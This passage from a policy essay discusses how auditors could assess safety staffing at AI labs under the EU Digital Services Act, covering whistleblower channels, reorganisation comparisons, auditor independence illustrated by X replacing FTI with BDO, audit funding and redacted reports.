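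Interviews within a company won't reach everyone. The European Commission runs an anonymous channel where employees of large platforms and search engines can send documents about harmful practices. Once the extra DSA duties apply to ChatGPT, OpenAI's employees should be able to use the channel for matters that the DSA covers. Auditors can use these tips to decide where to look, but the number of tips is a poor measure of how harmful a company's practices are, because employees may report more when they trust the channel.

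### Comparing results before and after a reorganisation

An auditor can use a reorganisation to check whether changes in staffing or authority affect results. The auditor would measure testing time before launches, the share of justified objections that managers followed, and response times to planted reports, then compare, say, the year before the reorganisation with the year after. An auditor who starts only after the reorganisation can recover some of the earlier data from records, but not response times to planted reports, because the reports have to be planted at the time.

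The auditor should check separately for lost knowledge. When a team's leaders leave, the auditor could ask the remaining staff to repeat an old safety test on an old model, using only the documents left behind. If they can't reproduce the earlier result, it could mean that the lab has lost some of its ability to test, whatever its headcount, or that the original test was unreliable. The auditor should therefore ask the people who designed the test to explain any difference, if they are willing.

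The comparison has the same weakness as the bank study. A lab might reorganise because it has just had an incident, and an incident also makes managers more careful. Responses would then improve even if the new structure did nothing. A team that kept its old structure could serve as a control if the incident affected both teams equally.

An improvement can also go unnoticed when models become more capable. If a lab doubles its testing time but its new model has five times as many dangerous skills to test, staff may finish a smaller share of the needed testing before launch. The auditor could ask experts to estimate how much testing each model needed, though the estimates would be rough.

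### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. In the first round of DSA audits, the consultancy FTI concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce risks. According to Albert, no other company got a negative opinion on those duties. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations and then hired a different auditor, BDO.

BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating, in line with guidance from an industry group it belongs to. The negative opinions X had received on these duties disappeared, although X had not followed the recommendations. The change may also explain a little of the fall in negative opinions across all companies, from 11% to 6% of obligations.

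The industry group's argument has some merit, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. But if auditors stay silent during investigations, the companies under the most suspicion get the least scrutiny. A staffing auditor could avoid much of this problem by reporting facts, such as that a company had 1,275 moderators or overruled four justified objections, without deciding whether it broke the law.

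Auditors sometimes criticize the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking the age of all its users and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors, its second such rating in a row. Among the 19 companies whose services had been through two rounds of audits by late 2025, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors. X's case shows that a company can replace a critical auditor, but it is too early to say how common this will become.

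The DSA bans audit fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one company. Neither rule stops a company from dropping an auditor after one bad report. A regulator could require companies to get its approval before replacing an auditor early, much as the DSA requires the management body to approve the removal of the head of compliance.

A stronger solution would be to have the regulator choose the auditor and charge the company. The Commission already charges large platforms and search engines a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them. Lawmakers could fund audits similarly. For a company with a net income of $10 billion, the current maximum is $5 million. For a company that makes a loss, it is presumably zero, so a fee for AI labs would have to be based on something else, such as revenue or spending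 on computing power.

### What the auditor can publish

AI labs have good reasons not to publish some of this information. The details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker, and a list of cancelled launches would interest competitors. But these reasons don't justify keeping auditors out. METR's 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring shows that a lab can give outside researchers deep access to its internal systems.

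The DSA allows two versions of an audit report. The company can remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but it must send the full version to the regulators and explain what it removed. The same arrangement could work for audits of safety staff at labs. The public version could give hours worked, testing time, and the number of objections that the lab followed or overruled, while the regulator would also see the staff's advice.

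A company could remove too much from the public version, and readers would have no way to tell. The auditor, who has seen both versions, could publicly state whether the removed material would change a reader's view of the results. For example, the company might report that it overruled its safety staff twice but omit that both cases concerned its most capable model.
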